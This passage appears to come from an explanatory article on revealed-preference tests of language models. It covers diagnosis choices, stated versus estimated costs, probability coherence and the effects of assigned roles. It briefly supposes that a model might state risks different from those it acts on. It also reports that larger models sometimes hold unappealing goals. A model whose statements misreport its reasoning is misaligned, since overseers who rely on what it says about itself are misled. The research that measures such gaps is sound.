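| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. That is true of the averages, but not of heart disease, where even GPT-5 at high effort left out a noticeable amount. Some of the violations may also have harmless causes. A model would violate the first condition if it rounded both 38% and 42% to 40% but acted on the unrounded figures, or if its answers varied at random between conversations.

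The results for the second condition were better. Choices clearly moved with stated beliefs in nine of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on fever clearly violated the condition. The other six were inconclusive.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. A model's probability of disease should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after learning each possible answer to a further question, weighted by the probability it assigns to each answer. The language models broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities did. Models whose decisions matched their beliefs well did not necessarily have consistent probabilities.

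### Stated and revealed priorities

In a follow-up, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same models and settings to estimate the relative losses that each model's choices imply for a missed illness, a false diagnosis and a deferral. They assumed that a model chooses an action more often when its expected loss is lower, and found the loss ratios that made the observed choices most likely.

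The researchers also asked the models to state these costs. All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed illness was than a false diagnosis, compared with what their choices implied. The next table shows how often each model took the best action given its stated probability and each set of costs. For the last column, they put the model's own probability in the question and estimated the costs again.

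| | Stated costs | Estimated costs | Estimated costs, probability included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The comparison gives the estimated costs an advantage, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. In some settings the models also deferred nearly every time. A deferral cost close to zero predicts this without showing how a model weighs its errors. Constant deferral would also make the earlier paper's first condition easier to meet, since an action that never varies carries no information.

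Next, the researchers told the models which costs to use. The estimated costs usually moved in the right direction, but some fell short of the target and others overshot it. GPT-5's moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases at high effort and 25% at minimal effort, and DeepSeek's did so most often. GPT-5's estimated costs at high effort were the most likely to land close to the target.

When the models were given the true probability of disease, they acted as if deferring had a lower utility than before. If the probability had changed only their beliefs, the researchers could have predicted its benefit by holding the estimated utilities fixed. But the predicted and actual benefits had a slightly negative correlation, −0.26. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers estimated the utilities again after supplying the probability, though part of the rise is automatic because the new estimates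 use the decisions they then help to predict.

These estimates also depend on the models acting on the probabilities they state. Suppose a model that can't defer diagnoses illness whenever it takes the risk to be above 20%, but states twice the risk it acts on. An observer who trusts its statements will put the threshold at 40% and conclude that the model treats a missed illness as 1.5 times as bad as a false diagnosis, when its choices treat it as four times as bad. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors of about 10% in the probabilities changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%, but a consistent exaggeration would not average out as random errors do.

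### Tests that need no correct answers

Testing NIAS, NIAC or NIS requires the true state for each case, as does checking whether actions carry information that the stated probability leaves out. But checking whether choices change with stated beliefs, or whether stated probabilities are consistent with one another, requires only the model's answers. Andrews proposes evaluating language models with more tests that need only their answers. He starts from theorems like the one for NIAS, whose conditions are both necessary and sufficient. A model that meets such conditions will pass any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same answers.

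Besides Echenique and Saito's axiom for purchases of bets, Andrews suggests Afriat's test for spending on ordinary goods and Bruno de Finetti's test for probabilities. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is consistent exactly when nobody can combine bets at those odds to make a certain profit. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain 50%, and someone sells it a bet on each that pays 50 cents if it wins, for a total stake of $1. At those odds the model pays 30 cents for the first bet and 25 cents for the second. The seller collects 55 cents and pays out 50, gaining 5 cents whatever the weather. Andrews uses the largest certain profit for a fixed total stake as a score, which is zero when the probabilities are consistent. Developers could report the score or train a model to reduce it.

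Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and scored above 0.997 on average, where 1 is perfect consistency. He notes that larger tests with more goods would be harder to pass. As of August 2026, he knew of no study that had applied Echenique and Saito's axiom to a language model.

Andrews stresses that consistency does not guarantee good behaviour. A model could satisfy every axiom while acting on terrible beliefs and aims, and training it to be more consistent would correct neither. He cites Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models come closer to maximising expected utility but sometimes have unappealing goals. Later tests found considerable inconsistency in such models, so researchers still disagree about how coherent those goals are.

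### How machines differ from human subjects

Language models are much easier to question repeatedly than people, who get tired and remember their earlier answers. A model starts each new conversation afresh, so researchers can put the same case to it many times and estimate how often it takes each action. They can also ask for its beliefs without influencing its later decisions. But repeating a case doesn't add new patients. Yamin and colleagues put each case to the models five times, so the 1,000 answers in each setting covered only 200 independent diagnoses. Repetition also takes much more computing time when an experiment requires retraining. The pneumonia study took about 1,800 hours on specialised processors.

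Models may also answer the same problem differently when it is reworded. Andrews would describe each problem in several ways and count any inconsistency as a violation. NIAS can allow such inconsistency because the wording can be part of the signal, so a model that responded to irrelevant phrases could still pass.

An experimenter can pay a person $10 and assume that the person wants the money, but a language model has no obvious equivalent reward. Yamin and colleagues therefore do not assume particular utilities in their first paper. The X-ray network's loss function is known exactly, but it applies only during training. After that, a wrong score has no consequence for the network, so the "incentives" describe how engineers trained it.

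Finally, the tests assume that all the choices come from one decision maker. A language model can answer as a cautious doctor in one conversation and as a gambler in the next, and combining those answers causes the same problem as pooling choices from people with different preferences. Andrews therefore recommends assigning one role for each set of questions and testing consistency within it. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a specialist role, such as a biotechnology expert, made its budget choices much less consistent. Researchers need to fix the roles before they see the answers, because otherwise they could explain away every failure by attributing each inconsistent choice to a different role.
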